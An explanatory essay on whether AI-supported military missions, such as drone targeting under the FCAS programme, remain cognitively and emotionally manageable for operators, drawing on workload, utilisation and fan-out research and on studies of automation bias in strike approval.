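# Ensuring military missions are mentally and emotionally realisable by the people who carry them out

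## What it means for a mission to be mentally and emotionally realisable

A military mission is mentally and emotionally realisable when the people responsible for it can do its tasks in time, use real judgement while doing them, and live with having done them. Planners have long asked whether aircraft, sensors and weapons can carry out a mission. Asking the same about people has become more pressing as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), because software can now find targets and prepare attacks faster than a person can check them. The wording comes from Wolfgang Koch, a German physicist and chief scientist at the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, who treated people's limits as a problem for the engineers who build the system.

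One of the missions in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022), worked out with German air force officers, shows the problem. An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of a crewed jet to find enemy air defence vehicles. Software highlights each vehicle on a screen, with its type and a level of certainty. An operator has to recognise and identify all the relevant ones. For any vehicle, the operator can open a window showing a magnified image, the features the software recognised, the sensor that weighed most in the classification, and a check against the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when force is allowed).

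Suppose, hypothetically, that the software highlights twelve vehicles, the aircraft can stay in position for two minutes, and a careful look through the window takes thirty seconds. Checking all twelve carefully would take six minutes, so the operator can either check four and accept the software's classification of the other eight, or glance at each of the twelve for ten seconds. All the machines work and the mission is technically feasible, but either way the operator approves most of the vehicles without properly judging them.

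### Koch's three tasks

Koch starts from an old question, how to decide well on the basis of what one recognises as true, and turns it into three tasks for systems engineering:

1. Design AI-based automation so that human beings are "mentally and emotionally able to master each situation".
2. Find technical design principles that make it easier to use AI responsibly in defence.
3. Guarantee that human decision makers always have "full superiority of information, decision-making, and options of action".

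Later in the paper, Koch gives a shorter version with only two tasks, which applies the mental and emotional demand only to "cognitive assistance", his term for software that fuses sensor data into a picture of the situation. "Volitive assistance", which turns a commander's decision into long chains of automatic commands, has to secure the superiority of information and options instead. Read strictly, the shorter version would require engineers to make the picture manageable but not to address the strain of setting off the attack. The longer version is better to work from because it covers all the automation, and the operator in the example needs help both seeing the vehicles and releasing or withholding a strike.

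Two years later, Koch (2024) restated the three tasks in *Information Fusion for Defence* and replaced "emotionally" with "psychologically". The change is small, but it loses the distinction between thinking and feeling. "Emotionally" refers to feelings such as fear, guilt or pity, while "psychologically" is broader and overlaps with "mentally". The older wording is more useful for design because a person can keep up with every task on the screen and still find the work unbearable.

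Neither version includes a threshold. Koch does not say how many decisions an hour are too many, how many seconds an approval needs at minimum, or how much distress is acceptable. This is a bit odd, because the 2022 paper does give numbers for the machine. Koch points to military reporting procedures in which "possibly" means a certainty below 30 per cent, "likely" 30 to 90 per cent and "probable" more than 90 per cent, and discusses a rule under which the system may classify someone as a combatant only above a set probability. The words "each situation" are also a problem because, taken literally, they require a guarantee for every situation that could ever arise, which no trial could confirm. An engineer who wants to meet the demand has to choose the situations and the limits first.

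### Where the demand comes from

The tasks grew out of discussions about the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish plan for a crewed fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them through a network called the combat cloud. Airbus and the Fraunhofer research organisation set up a working group on the responsible use of new technologies in the system. The group's FCAS Forum website, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists sixteen experts, including a novelist, a theologian, security researchers, a Foreign Office official and Airbus's chief architect for FCAS. None of the entries mentions psychology, medicine or human factors (the study of how people work with machines), although Koch's institute has "ergonomics" in its name. That may partly explain why the demand was stated as a principle, with no way to measure whether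 a mission meets it.

Koch described the group's method in Ethics and Armed Forces' *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a joint interview with the retired German general Ansgar Rieks. The members searched the cycle that every mission runs through (observe, orient, decide, act, then assess the result) for ethically critical points. Observing and orienting seemed perhaps less critical to them, though someone still has to check whether the picture on the screen is true. For deciding and acting, they deliberately provoked dilemmas and looked for technical ways to defuse them. Koch said the cycle runs so fast that the person in it needs support from machines. This work led to the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulator in which soldiers try out AI-supported targeting, including the stress involved. Koch sees some similarity to IEEE 7000, a standard for building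 values into the design of systems.

The moral idea goes back at least to Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the general who shaped the concept of West Germany's post-war armed forces. He thought that the deadlier and farther-reaching weapons become, the more necessary it is that the "people behind the weapons know what they are doing". He also warned that a soldier without moral commitment risks becoming a "mere functionary of violence". Koch quotes both remarks. Baudissin did not oppose machines, and in 1957 he expected automation to free human intelligence and labour for the work that suits human beings.

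Knowing what one is doing, in this sense, takes more than knowing the procedure. The operator who approves twelve vehicles in two minutes may know the procedure perfectly without knowing what was in the eight pictures that nobody examined. Koch later tied the point to the dignity of the soldier, which in his view includes the dignity of the opponent. If that is right, limiting the operator's workload also protects the people in the pictures.

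In June 2026, the German chancellor and the French president agreed to abandon the joint fighter at the centre of FCAS, nine years after the programme's launch, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* (2026). In *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, Sprenger (2026) attributed the failure to years of quarrelling between Airbus and the French firm Dassault over leadership and intellectual property. Germany has not chosen a replacement. In *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, Linnemann (2026) reported in mid-November that the defence minister wants to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or start a new European one.

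The combat cloud may continue without the jet. German officials told Breaking Defense that the two countries plan to salvage the technology side of the project, and Björn Fägersten argues in *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, that a shared digital backbone could be Europe's biggest strategic opportunity in this field. The cloud matters more than the aircraft for Koch's tasks because the software that highlights targets and passes on commands depends on it. But for now Germany has no settled programme that could include these tasks as obligations.

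### Three parts of the demand

The demand to "master each situation" is too broad to test as a whole, so the definition at the start of this section splits it into doing the tasks in time, making judgements while doing them, and living with them afterwards. This split is an interpretation, because Koch's tasks are about mastering situations, not realisable missions, and do not divide the demand this way. His texts support some parts of the split better than others.

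Koch clearly supports the part about time, since he names the ever-shrinking time for human involvement as a central difficulty of deciding on weapons. He is just as clear about judgement. He wants the operator to give "meaningful authorization", a balanced and conscious decision, and objects to soldiers confirming a recommendation out of trust in the system without weighing it. The part about the aftermath has the least support, because mastering a situation most naturally refers to the time one spends in it. The best evidence that Koch also cares about what follows is a remark in his interview with Ethics and Armed Forces. He said that software can draw up the picture, the options and their probable consequences, but that helping a soldier to develop a feeling for the situation and remain "morally intact" is much more difficult.

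The design of a system and its crew determines how many strikes one person authorises in a shift, how close the camera goes, and whether the same person must then watch the result. Someone makes these choices, knowingly or not, and if the requirements leave out the aftermath, that person will make them without considering how they affect the crew afterwards. Doctors, chaplains and commanders also have a role in dealing with the aftermath, and engineers cannot control how a person's conscience will respond.

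A mission can meet one of the three parts and fail another. An operator who approves each vehicle within ten seconds finishes the task in time but hardly judges at all. Another judges every vehicle well but lies awake for months over a strike that was lawful and correct. A third sleeps soundly because he never looked closely, so an absence of distress does not prove that a mission was realisable. Meeting one part can also make another harder to meet. The magnified image that helps an operator judge a target may also show the people standing next to it, which may make the strike harder to live with.

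### Load, support and approval

A mission's responsible personnel are the commanders, operators and staff who decide, authorise or supervise in it and answer for the result. Their cognitive load, or workload, is the demand their tasks place on their limited attention, memory and time. In the example, it rises with every vehicle the software highlights and falls with every extra second the aircraft can stay. Emotional load is the strain of fear, responsibility, killing or witnessing harm, and it does not necessarily rise and fall with workload. One vehicle with a family beside it may cause more emotional strain than twelve in an empty field, and an operator whose screen shows no alerts can still dread the next alarm.

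Emotional load also has two time scales, which people often confuse. Acute stress occurs during an event and shortly after it. The heart beats faster and attention narrows, and in most people both return to normal. Lasting harm persists for months or years and includes moral injury, the distress of having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A person may go through severe acute stress without lasting harm, or may be harmed by an act that felt routine at the time. Readings taken during a mission are therefore not enough to show how it will affect people later.

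Decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The highlighted vehicles and the magnified image window are both examples. Authorisation is a person's deliberate approval of an action that a machine has proposed or will carry out. "Deliberate" is the most important word in that definition because recording a click is much easier than recording the thought behind it.

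Finally, engineers distinguish a requirement, which states what a system must achieve, from verification, which checks whether the system achieves it. "The operator must not be overloaded" is too vague to verify, because two honest testers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the system meets it. A usable version for the example might be "In nine runs out of ten, a trained operator completes the full check of every highlighted vehicle before the aircraft has to leave." To verify it, testers would put real crews into a simulator and count how often they complete the full check in time. People with the authority to do so would still have to decide whether nine out of ten is good enough.

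### When "a human decides" protects nobody

Governments and manufacturers often answer worries about AI in weapons by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. How much this is worth depends on how often that human would stop a wrong proposal. Let *e* be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong and *c* the share of those wrong proposals that the operator catches. The share of all proposals that are wrong and go through anyway is then

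*e* × (1 − *c*).

If 5 proposals in 100 are wrong, an operator who has time to look carefully at all of them and catches four out of five errors lets one through. The operator in the example has time to look carefully at only a third of the vehicles. If errors are spread evenly and the remaining vehicles pass unchecked, *c*, the share of errors caught, drops from 0.8 to about 0.27, and between three and four errors get through. At *c* = 0 the result is the same as with a fully automatic weapon, except that it comes later and a person can be blamed for it. The numbers are again invented, but the argument does not depend on them. The operator's load lowers *c*, and a rule that only requires a human in the chain does not specify how high *c* must be.

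The formula also slightly overstates human judgement, because it leaves out cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right. Rieks gave Ethics and Armed Forces two contrasting examples from civil aviation. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, the aircraft's own anti-collision systems would have prevented the crash if a controller under enormous pressure had not intervened. In 2009, however, an airline pilot landed safely on the Hudson River, a choice that the automation would almost certainly have rejected. That pilot also had very little time, so time pressure alone does not rule out good judgement.

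An overloaded operator is also still held accountable. Koch holds that people can be called responsible only if they take on responsibility freely, and they hardly seem to do so when the mission moves too fast for them to refuse. According to Rieks, if operators follow the machine and the result is bad, people ask why they were not experienced enough to distrust it, and if they overrule it and the result is bad, people ask why they ignored such a good system.

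One can share this worry and still favour AI support, as Rieks does. He argues that people can stay in the decision because software does the fast, high-volume work, and that a force that gave it up would keep its responsibility intact but lose every conflict. He has a point, because without the highlighting the operator would have to search the whole landscape in the same two minutes. But one of his examples shows how hard it is to tell whether the person is still judging. When the German air force tested AI in operational planning, the operators confirmed that they would always have made the choice the AI suggested. Rieks found this unsatisfying because an adviser that always agrees is of little use. The result also doesn't show whether the operators weighed each suggestion or merely went along with it, which could only be tested with suggestions known to be wrong.

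In the international debate over autonomous weapons, this issue is discussed as meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep substantial rather than nominal control over the use of force. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is no consensus on what the term means, and that the United Nations expert group on such weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step, whereas a commander sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome and trusts subordinates with the rest. Koch finds meaningful human control as open to interpretation as any legal term and prefers to insist that a specific person is always responsible. Rieks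 views it more favourably, as a middle way between banning the technology and using it without limits.

Requiring command instead of control can move the problem of load but does not remove it. Koch's example is a frigate under attack from sea-skimming missiles. The crew sees them so late that the defences have to run fully automatically, and no human approves each shot. The commander decides beforehand whether to switch the system on, and others have set its parameters even earlier. This mission fails under a strict reading of control because nobody judges each engagement. It can still satisfy a requirement for command if the commander had the time and knowledge to judge what the system would do once it was on, and can afterwards answer for shots he did not choose individually.

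## How much one person can attend to, decide and supervise

People who command a highly automated system still have to notice what is happening, work out what it means and decide what to do, just like people who approve every shot, and they have limited attention for all of this. Engineers and psychologists have studied these limits for decades, first in pilots and air traffic controllers and later in people who supervise several uncrewed vehicles at once. Designers can use their methods early on to check whether a crew will have enough time for its tasks, but the methods are less good at showing whether the crew will judge well in that time.

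### Why some tasks interfere with each other

Most drivers can follow a conversation on a quiet road, but they cannot read a letter while watching the traffic. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explained the difference with multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several separate, limited mental resources and that two tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. Tasks can compete for the eyes or the ears. They can also compete for spatial thinking, which people use for routes and distances, or for verbal thinking, which they use for words and numbers. Two tasks may also need the same kind of response, such as a hand movement.

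The operator in the earlier example has to check twelve vehicles on a screen. A message about fuel takes the operator's eyes off the vehicles if it is written, but not if it is spoken. However, even a spoken question about which vehicle is closest to the bridge interferes with this checking, because answering it needs the same spatial thinking as reading the map.

Wickens and two colleagues studied people who had to fly small drones and search the ground at the same time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of such experiments, summarises the results. An unaided person could manage one drone, and a person with an autopilot or automatic alerts could manage two. Sound alerts helped only with the tasks they signalled, but automating a task also improved performance on the person's remaining tasks, presumably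 because it freed attention for them. Performance still fell as workload rose, even when the automation was perfectly reliable.

Using different senses helps only up to a point, because people find it much harder to make two decisions at once than to see and hear at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, assume that a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. People can switch quickly between problems, but the other problems have to wait, and after each switch people need time to work out where they were. Sometimes they never return to the earlier task. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew who were working through a checklist in 1987 when air traffic control called with a new clearance. The crew forgot to finish the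 list and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and 154 people died.

### How busy is too busy

Utilisation is the share of available time that a person spends on tasks. Suppose an operator receives 12 alerts in 5 minutes and needs 20 seconds for each. The work takes 12 × 20 = 240 seconds out of 300, so utilisation is 80 per cent. By the same calculation, fully checking the twelve highlighted vehicles would take 300 per cent of the available time, so one person could not do it.

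Designers often set a ceiling of about 70 per cent on the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators perform significantly worse above that level. They cite three earlier studies, including an experiment with missile operators by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, described below. Under this rule the operator with 12 alerts has too much to do, and 10 alerts, at 67 per cent, would be just acceptable.

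There is a good reason to set a ceiling well below 100 per cent. When alerts arrive at random moments, some of them will arrive while the operator is still dealing with another one, and the busier the operator is, the longer they wait. For alerts that take 20 seconds each, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

| Utilisation | Average wait before the operator starts on an alert |
|---|---|
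| 50 per cent | 10 seconds |
| 70 per cent | 23 seconds |
| 80 per cent | 40 seconds |
| 90 per cent | 90 seconds |

The wait grows faster and faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. The safe level of utilisation depends on how long an alert can wait. A routine status report can wait for 90 seconds, while a missile warning may be useless after 10. The 70 per cent ceiling is a rule of thumb for spotting bad designs early, and a crew working at 65 per cent may still be unsafe.

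Utilisation is also hard to measure. It should include the time a person spends looking and thinking, but software mostly records clicks, so an operator who studies a picture for ten seconds before touching anything may count as idle. Cummings and Mitchell tracked people's cursor movements and still could not tell when someone had mentally switched from one aircraft to another. Even a perfect measurement would count ten seconds spent confirming a fuel reading the same as ten seconds spent deciding whether the person beside a vehicle is a combatant.

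### What averages hide

Two operators with the same utilisation can have very different experiences. If the 12 alerts arrive evenly, one every 25 seconds, the operator finishes each one 5 seconds before the next arrives. If instead six arrive together at the start and the other six three minutes later, the operator works for two minutes without a break, has nothing to do for one minute and then works for another two. Utilisation is still 80 per cent, but the last alert in each group waits 100 seconds before the operator looks at it. If every alert needs an answer within one minute, the operator answers all 12 in time when they arrive evenly, but only six when they arrive in bursts.

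Averaging over a longer period hides the problem further. If nothing else happened in that hour, the average for the hour would be below 7 per cent, and the operator would appear to have almost nothing to do. Bursts are likely in combat, because an enemy who sends several missiles has good reason to make them arrive together. To judge whether the crew can cope, a designer should look at the busiest few minutes and the longest time anything had to wait.

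### Too little to do

People also perform badly when they have too little to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets during long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. Within half an hour they were missing more double steps, although the task had become no harder. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

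Cummings and Mitchell describe the same danger for people supervising uncrewed aircraft. Operators can lose track of the situation when workload is high, because too many things compete for their attention, and when it is low, because they get bored or assume that all is well. They may then take seconds or minutes to notice an aircraft in trouble.

The laboratory results may overstate the decline, because watching a blank dial is duller than working in a real control room, where operators can talk to each other and may have been told that an attack is likely. But automation tends to make real jobs more like Mackworth's task, because it takes over the routine work and leaves people waiting for rare events. The frigate crew in Koch's example may watch an empty radar picture for hours and then have seconds to understand what the defences are doing. The crew's utilisation over that watch would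 be very low, so a designer who checked only that it stayed below 70 per cent would find no problem.

### From busy time to a number of vehicles

Armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles, where today several people often operate one. The number a person can supervise at once is called the fan-out, and the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked out a simple way to estimate it for ground robots. It needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can manage alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. The fan-out is then

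FO = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a vehicle can manage alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it manages alone, the operator has time to attend to 90 / 30 = 3 others, which makes 4 vehicles in total. The operator attends to each in turn for 30 seconds, and after two minutes the first needs help again.

This works only if every vehicle needs help at exactly the right moment and the operator never pauses. Four vehicles keep the operator busy for all 120 seconds of the cycle, which is a utilisation of 100 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT), the time in which a vehicle already needs help and is not getting any:

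FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With 15 seconds of waiting, the example gives 90 / 45 + 1 = 3 vehicles. Each vehicle's cycle now lasts 90 + 15 + 30 = 135 seconds, and the operator spends 90 of those seconds on the three vehicles, a utilisation of 67 per cent. This falls just under the usual ceiling because of the numbers chosen here, but including waiting time does give the operator some of the slack that the simpler formula leaves out.

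Vehicles wait for two reasons. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed that there is a problem. To find out how much each contributes, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. There were four versions of the software, with three people using each:

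- a plain table of the schedule;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended changes;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder sessions into the formula, the predicted number of aircraft per person fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the software that fired by itself, so even there the aircraft lost a good deal of time because people had missed something.

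The version that warned of busy periods backfired. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the future schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention immediately. In the harder sessions, most of the time aircraft spent waiting for attention built up late, in a few large queues, when several difficult changes coincided. These operators could not properly control even four aircraft. The software was meant to spread their workload, but it gave them another task that needed the same visual attention and spatial thinking as the mission.

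Three people per version is very few, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from the results. They also counted an operator as unaware if an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so someone who was silently thinking about that aircraft would have counted as unaware too. More vehicles also make longer queues, so waits measured with four aircraft cannot simply be used to predict what would happen with eight. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, and it is best used that way.

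For weapons, fan-out is also hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a proper interaction. If the 30 seconds in the example are spent looking carefully at a target, an operator who glances at each target for 10 seconds has a fan-out of 90 / 10 + 1 = 10 instead of 4, before accounting for waiting time, but only because the operator judges each target less carefully. A fan-out figure for a targeting system is therefore meaningless unless the interaction time comes from people who were catching the errors they were supposed to catch.

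### Twelve missiles

In the best-known experiment on how many weapons one person can direct, Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 Navy personnel with 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tactical Tomahawks, US Navy cruise missiles that operators can redirect in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves. The operator watched their progress on a map and, when an urgent target appeared, chose which missile to redirect under set rules of engagement. A table on a second screen listed which missiles could still be redirected and where they could go.

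Operators could handle up to 12 missiles, but their performance was clearly worse with 16. The 70 per cent ceiling is partly based on this study, so the study cannot independently confirm it. It does show that there is a limit on decisions even when the person does no flying or steering.

Cummings also used the experiment to measure how much attention the operators had to spare. A simulated superior occasionally texted them questions, such as how many targets had been destroyed, and she timed their replies. They took longer to reply while redirecting a missile than while just watching. Their workload rose and their overall performance fell as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles grew.

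The instructors had told everyone repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that messages were the least important task, but many people still answered all their messages before turning to an urgent target. Cummings counted a person as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the alert, and found that chatty people had lower overall scores. The correlation was moderate (−0.29), and she had not planned this analysis in advance. The messages may have distracted people, or people who were already struggling with the missiles may have turned to something easier. Either way, a workload calculation that assumes operators will do the most important task first would have been wrong for many of them.

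### A hundred robots

Sixteen missiles were too many for one person in that experiment, but Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. Their evidence is from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for using swarms of small robots in cities. In its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time directed drones and ground robots through a mock town. On most of the main days, the swarm included more than 80 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones. The commander sat in a room without a view of the robots and saw the town in a virtual reality headset.

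Adams and colleagues recorded data in 12 shifts. Every five seconds an algorithm used readings such as heart rate, breathing and speech to estimate the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload, or 3.1 per cent. (The paper gives 3.2, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of all of them.)

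That average obscures bursts, as it did with the invented alerts. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander was in overload in 7.7 per cent of the estimates, and in 16.2 per cent during the 35 minutes when most of the visitors were present. The longest unbroken overload came shortly after they had left, when the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, out of action or in need of new batteries. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, longer than the two minutes the operator in the targeting example has for the whole task.

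There are good reasons to be cautious about these workload estimates. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system and spent four years on the project. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average value from a model for visual workload. This is a serious gap because commanders work mostly with their eyes, and a fixed value cannot rise when the display fills up. On the other hand, stress seems to have pushed some estimates too high. On the visitors' day, the algorithm showed heavy physical work at moments when the commander was hardly moving but felt very stressed. No estimate fell low enough to count as underload, but the exercises were busy and lasted one to three and a half hours, so they cannot show how the same commander would do on a long, quiet watch.

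Even taken at face value, the result does not contradict the missile experiment, because the two kinds of operator made different decisions. A missile operator had to choose a missile for each new target. The swarm commander usually gave an order such as "surveil this building", and software picked suitable robots nearby and worked out their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that a single person cannot drive so many vehicles, and compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The plan that launched the swarm on the visitors' day contained eight orders. Later that morning, the commander gave a single order meant for close to 60 robots, which counts as one task if workload is measured by decisions.

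The overloads support this explanation, since they often came when the commander had to deal with robots in more detail and their number mattered again. Some came after a mass launch, when robots blocked each other's way and the commander had to give extra orders to free them. Others came when the commander was checking which returning robots had finished their task and which were out of action.

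The commander also had much less to judge than a person who approves strikes. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and the software identified each tag by its number, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Other people changed the batteries, monitored safety in the field and ran the computer that passed on the orders. OFFSET therefore shows that one trained person with a team's support can direct the movements of about 100 robots, but not that one person can take responsibility for what 100 armed robots do.

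Other experiments show the same dependence on what the person still has to do. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier studies by how much of the work the software did:

| What the software did, besides keeping the vehicle stable | Most vehicles one person controlled |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 |
| Helped with either navigation or the mission tasks | 2 |
| Helped with navigation and usually proposed actions for approval | 4 to 5 |
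| Navigated entirely by itself, while the person approved or vetoed mission decisions | 8 to 12 |

The levels of automation were assigned after the studies were done, and the studies used different tasks. In most of them, experts simply judged whether performance was acceptable. The table therefore shows a trend and should not be used to look up a crew size. Each study also used only one type of vehicle, and mixed groups may be harder to supervise.

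How many aircraft one person can supervise also depends heavily on what counts as supervising, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise very different numbers for the same control station. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a set of studies with experienced operators, one person could monitor the technical condition of up to 15 uncrewed aircraft but control the missions and sensors of no more than three.

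Part of the difficulty is that vehicles affect each other. People in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* managed three aircraft fairly easily and found more than six harder. If every pair of aircraft needs coordinating, three aircraft make 3 pairs and six make 15, so the work can grow much faster than the fleet. Grouping the aircraft into teams helped, because people could direct a team and leave the coordination inside it to the software. OFFSET used the same solution, which has the drawback that the person knows less about what each aircraft is doing.

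### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

All these operators could give the vehicles most of their attention. A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen, as the planners of FCAS intended, also has to fly. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience into an F-16 simulator, with a tablet for directing four armed drones. In missions of up to 15 minutes, they had to tell real air defence radars from decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each signal and recommended an attack if the score was above 80 per cent. Participants could check the score against the individual drones' readings. To raise the workload, some missions also made them fly around fishing boats that had turned hostile.

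People identified more of the signals correctly when the software's recommendations were good. They followed bad recommendations less often, so they were not simply obeying the software, but they were also less accurate when the recommendations were bad. The results on workload are weaker. People who reported a higher workload were less accurate in one mission, but Scielzo and Lin found no such link in the other missions and suspect that the boats were too easy to avoid. Since everyone had four drones, the experiment cannot show how many drones would be too many for one person.

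In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately aircrew could judge information from a drone while flying. At the French air force academy, 40 young military aircrew, in two groups, flew a simulated jet at low altitude for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds a picture appeared in the cockpit, as if sent by a drone, with a statement about where a target lay in relation to another object. They had up to 10 seconds to decide whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would have been wrong about half the time. On the first flight, the two groups were wrong 48 and 51 per cent of the time.

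After that flight, one group spent 45 minutes practising 160 such judgements at a desk. The next day its error rate was down to 25 per cent, and its average response time had fallen from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. The group without practice still got 43 per cent wrong. The trained group had improved far more, but both groups felt a similar drop in workload from the first flight to the second. The aircrew's sense of their workload was therefore a poor guide to how well they were judging.

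The experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty came from flying, because Hurault and colleagues did not report how well the same people performed the task without flying. They mention competition for limited mental resources, and Wickens's theory would predict plenty of it, since low flying and reading the picture both need the eyes and spatial thinking. The judgement may also simply have been hard. Whatever the reason, on the first flight it took less than 8 seconds out of every 90, or about 9 per cent of the time. A designer who counted only the time spent on the drones would have concluded that the aircrew had plenty of capacity to spare, even though they were doing no better than guessing.

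## How AI support changes the work left to people

AI support usually takes over the slowest part of a targeting decision, finding the target and gathering information about it. People still have to judge whether the software is right and whether to attack, which takes less time but is harder to do well. This can make their work easier or harder, depending mostly on how many of these judgements they have to make and whether they can still recognise when the software is wrong.

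### One target, with and without AI

Suppose an analyst in a headquarters is looking for a missile launcher hidden among farms. Without AI, the analyst searches drone video and satellite images for suspicious vehicles and compares each one with intercepted radio messages and older reports. If a vehicle looks like a possible launcher, the analyst has to work out whether it is one and who else is nearby. A commander, usually with a legal adviser, then approves or refuses the strike.

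Decision support changes the first half of this. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, an overview of military AI systems, describe software that recognises objects in video, extracts useful information from phone calls and radio traffic, combines it all into one picture and ranks the possible actions. The analyst no longer has to search. Instead, a finished case appears on the screen with an image, a location and a score, and the analyst has to work out how the software arrived at it before deciding whether to believe it. With invented times, the change might look like this:

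| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search the images | 40 | 0 |
| Compare with messages and reports | 15 | 0 |
| Understand the software's result | 0 | 5 |
| Decide what the vehicle is and who is nearby | 10 | 10 |
| Approve or refuse the strike | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

If the team deals with one target at a time, it can now handle 21 targets in a seven-hour shift instead of 6. But the last two steps still take 15 minutes per target, so the team spends 315 minutes of each shift on them instead of 90. It is as busy as before, but it makes more than three times as many decisions about killing people, with less of the duller work in between.

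The old search was also less wasteful than the table suggests. An analyst who has watched the farms for 40 minutes may have noticed that a school bus stops there every afternoon. Someone who opens a finished case sees only the information the designers thought to include. Finding what the software missed would take another search, because checking its results wouldn't reveal it.

Wood and colleagues think the kind of software people use matters a great deal. Programs that process intelligence take over some of the analysis. Programs that nominate targets can let people hand the software the decision about who might die, even where the rules leave that decision to a person. Approving a finished case may also make that person more emotionally distant from the killing.

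### What happens to the time saved

Suppose a team receives 10 cases an hour and needs 6 minutes for each, which fills the hour. New software halves the time per case to 3 minutes, so the commander triples the number of cases to 30 an hour. The team now has 30 × 3 = 90 minutes of work every hour, 50% more than before, even though each case is easier.

In general, the load changes by a factor equal to the growth in cases divided by the speed-up, here 3 / 2 = 1.5. If the number of cases had doubled, the load would have stayed the same. The team now has 90 minutes of work per hour, a utilisation of 150 per cent, so the commander has to add people, let cases wait or accept that each case gets 2 minutes instead of 3. The last option is tempting because the team still completes 30 cases an hour and nobody outside the room can see that each one gets less time.

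Saving time doesn't always give people more cases to handle. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan describes an example from the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The enemy determines how many threats there are, so the aircrew gain time to react rather than more work, unless the software also sends many more warnings.

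An attacker, however, can choose how many targets to pursue. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that armed forces currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, they are using the time AI saves to attack more targets, leaving little of it for the people who check them.

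### Trials in which support helped

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) measured workload as well as performance. Two teams of 14 US soldiers each fought ten simulated missions over five days. Each team had two squads, each with a commander, three drivers and three gunners for one crewed and two robotic vehicles. In half the missions, software suggested when it might help to switch tasks or call a set manoeuvre, and the soldiers could pass tasks to each other.

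After every mission, the soldiers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire for rating how demanding work is. Mullins and Fiore measured performance by how quickly the team finished. They put both measures on a common scale and subtracted workload from performance. A soldier who reported average workload and whose team finished half a standard deviation faster than average would score +0.5.

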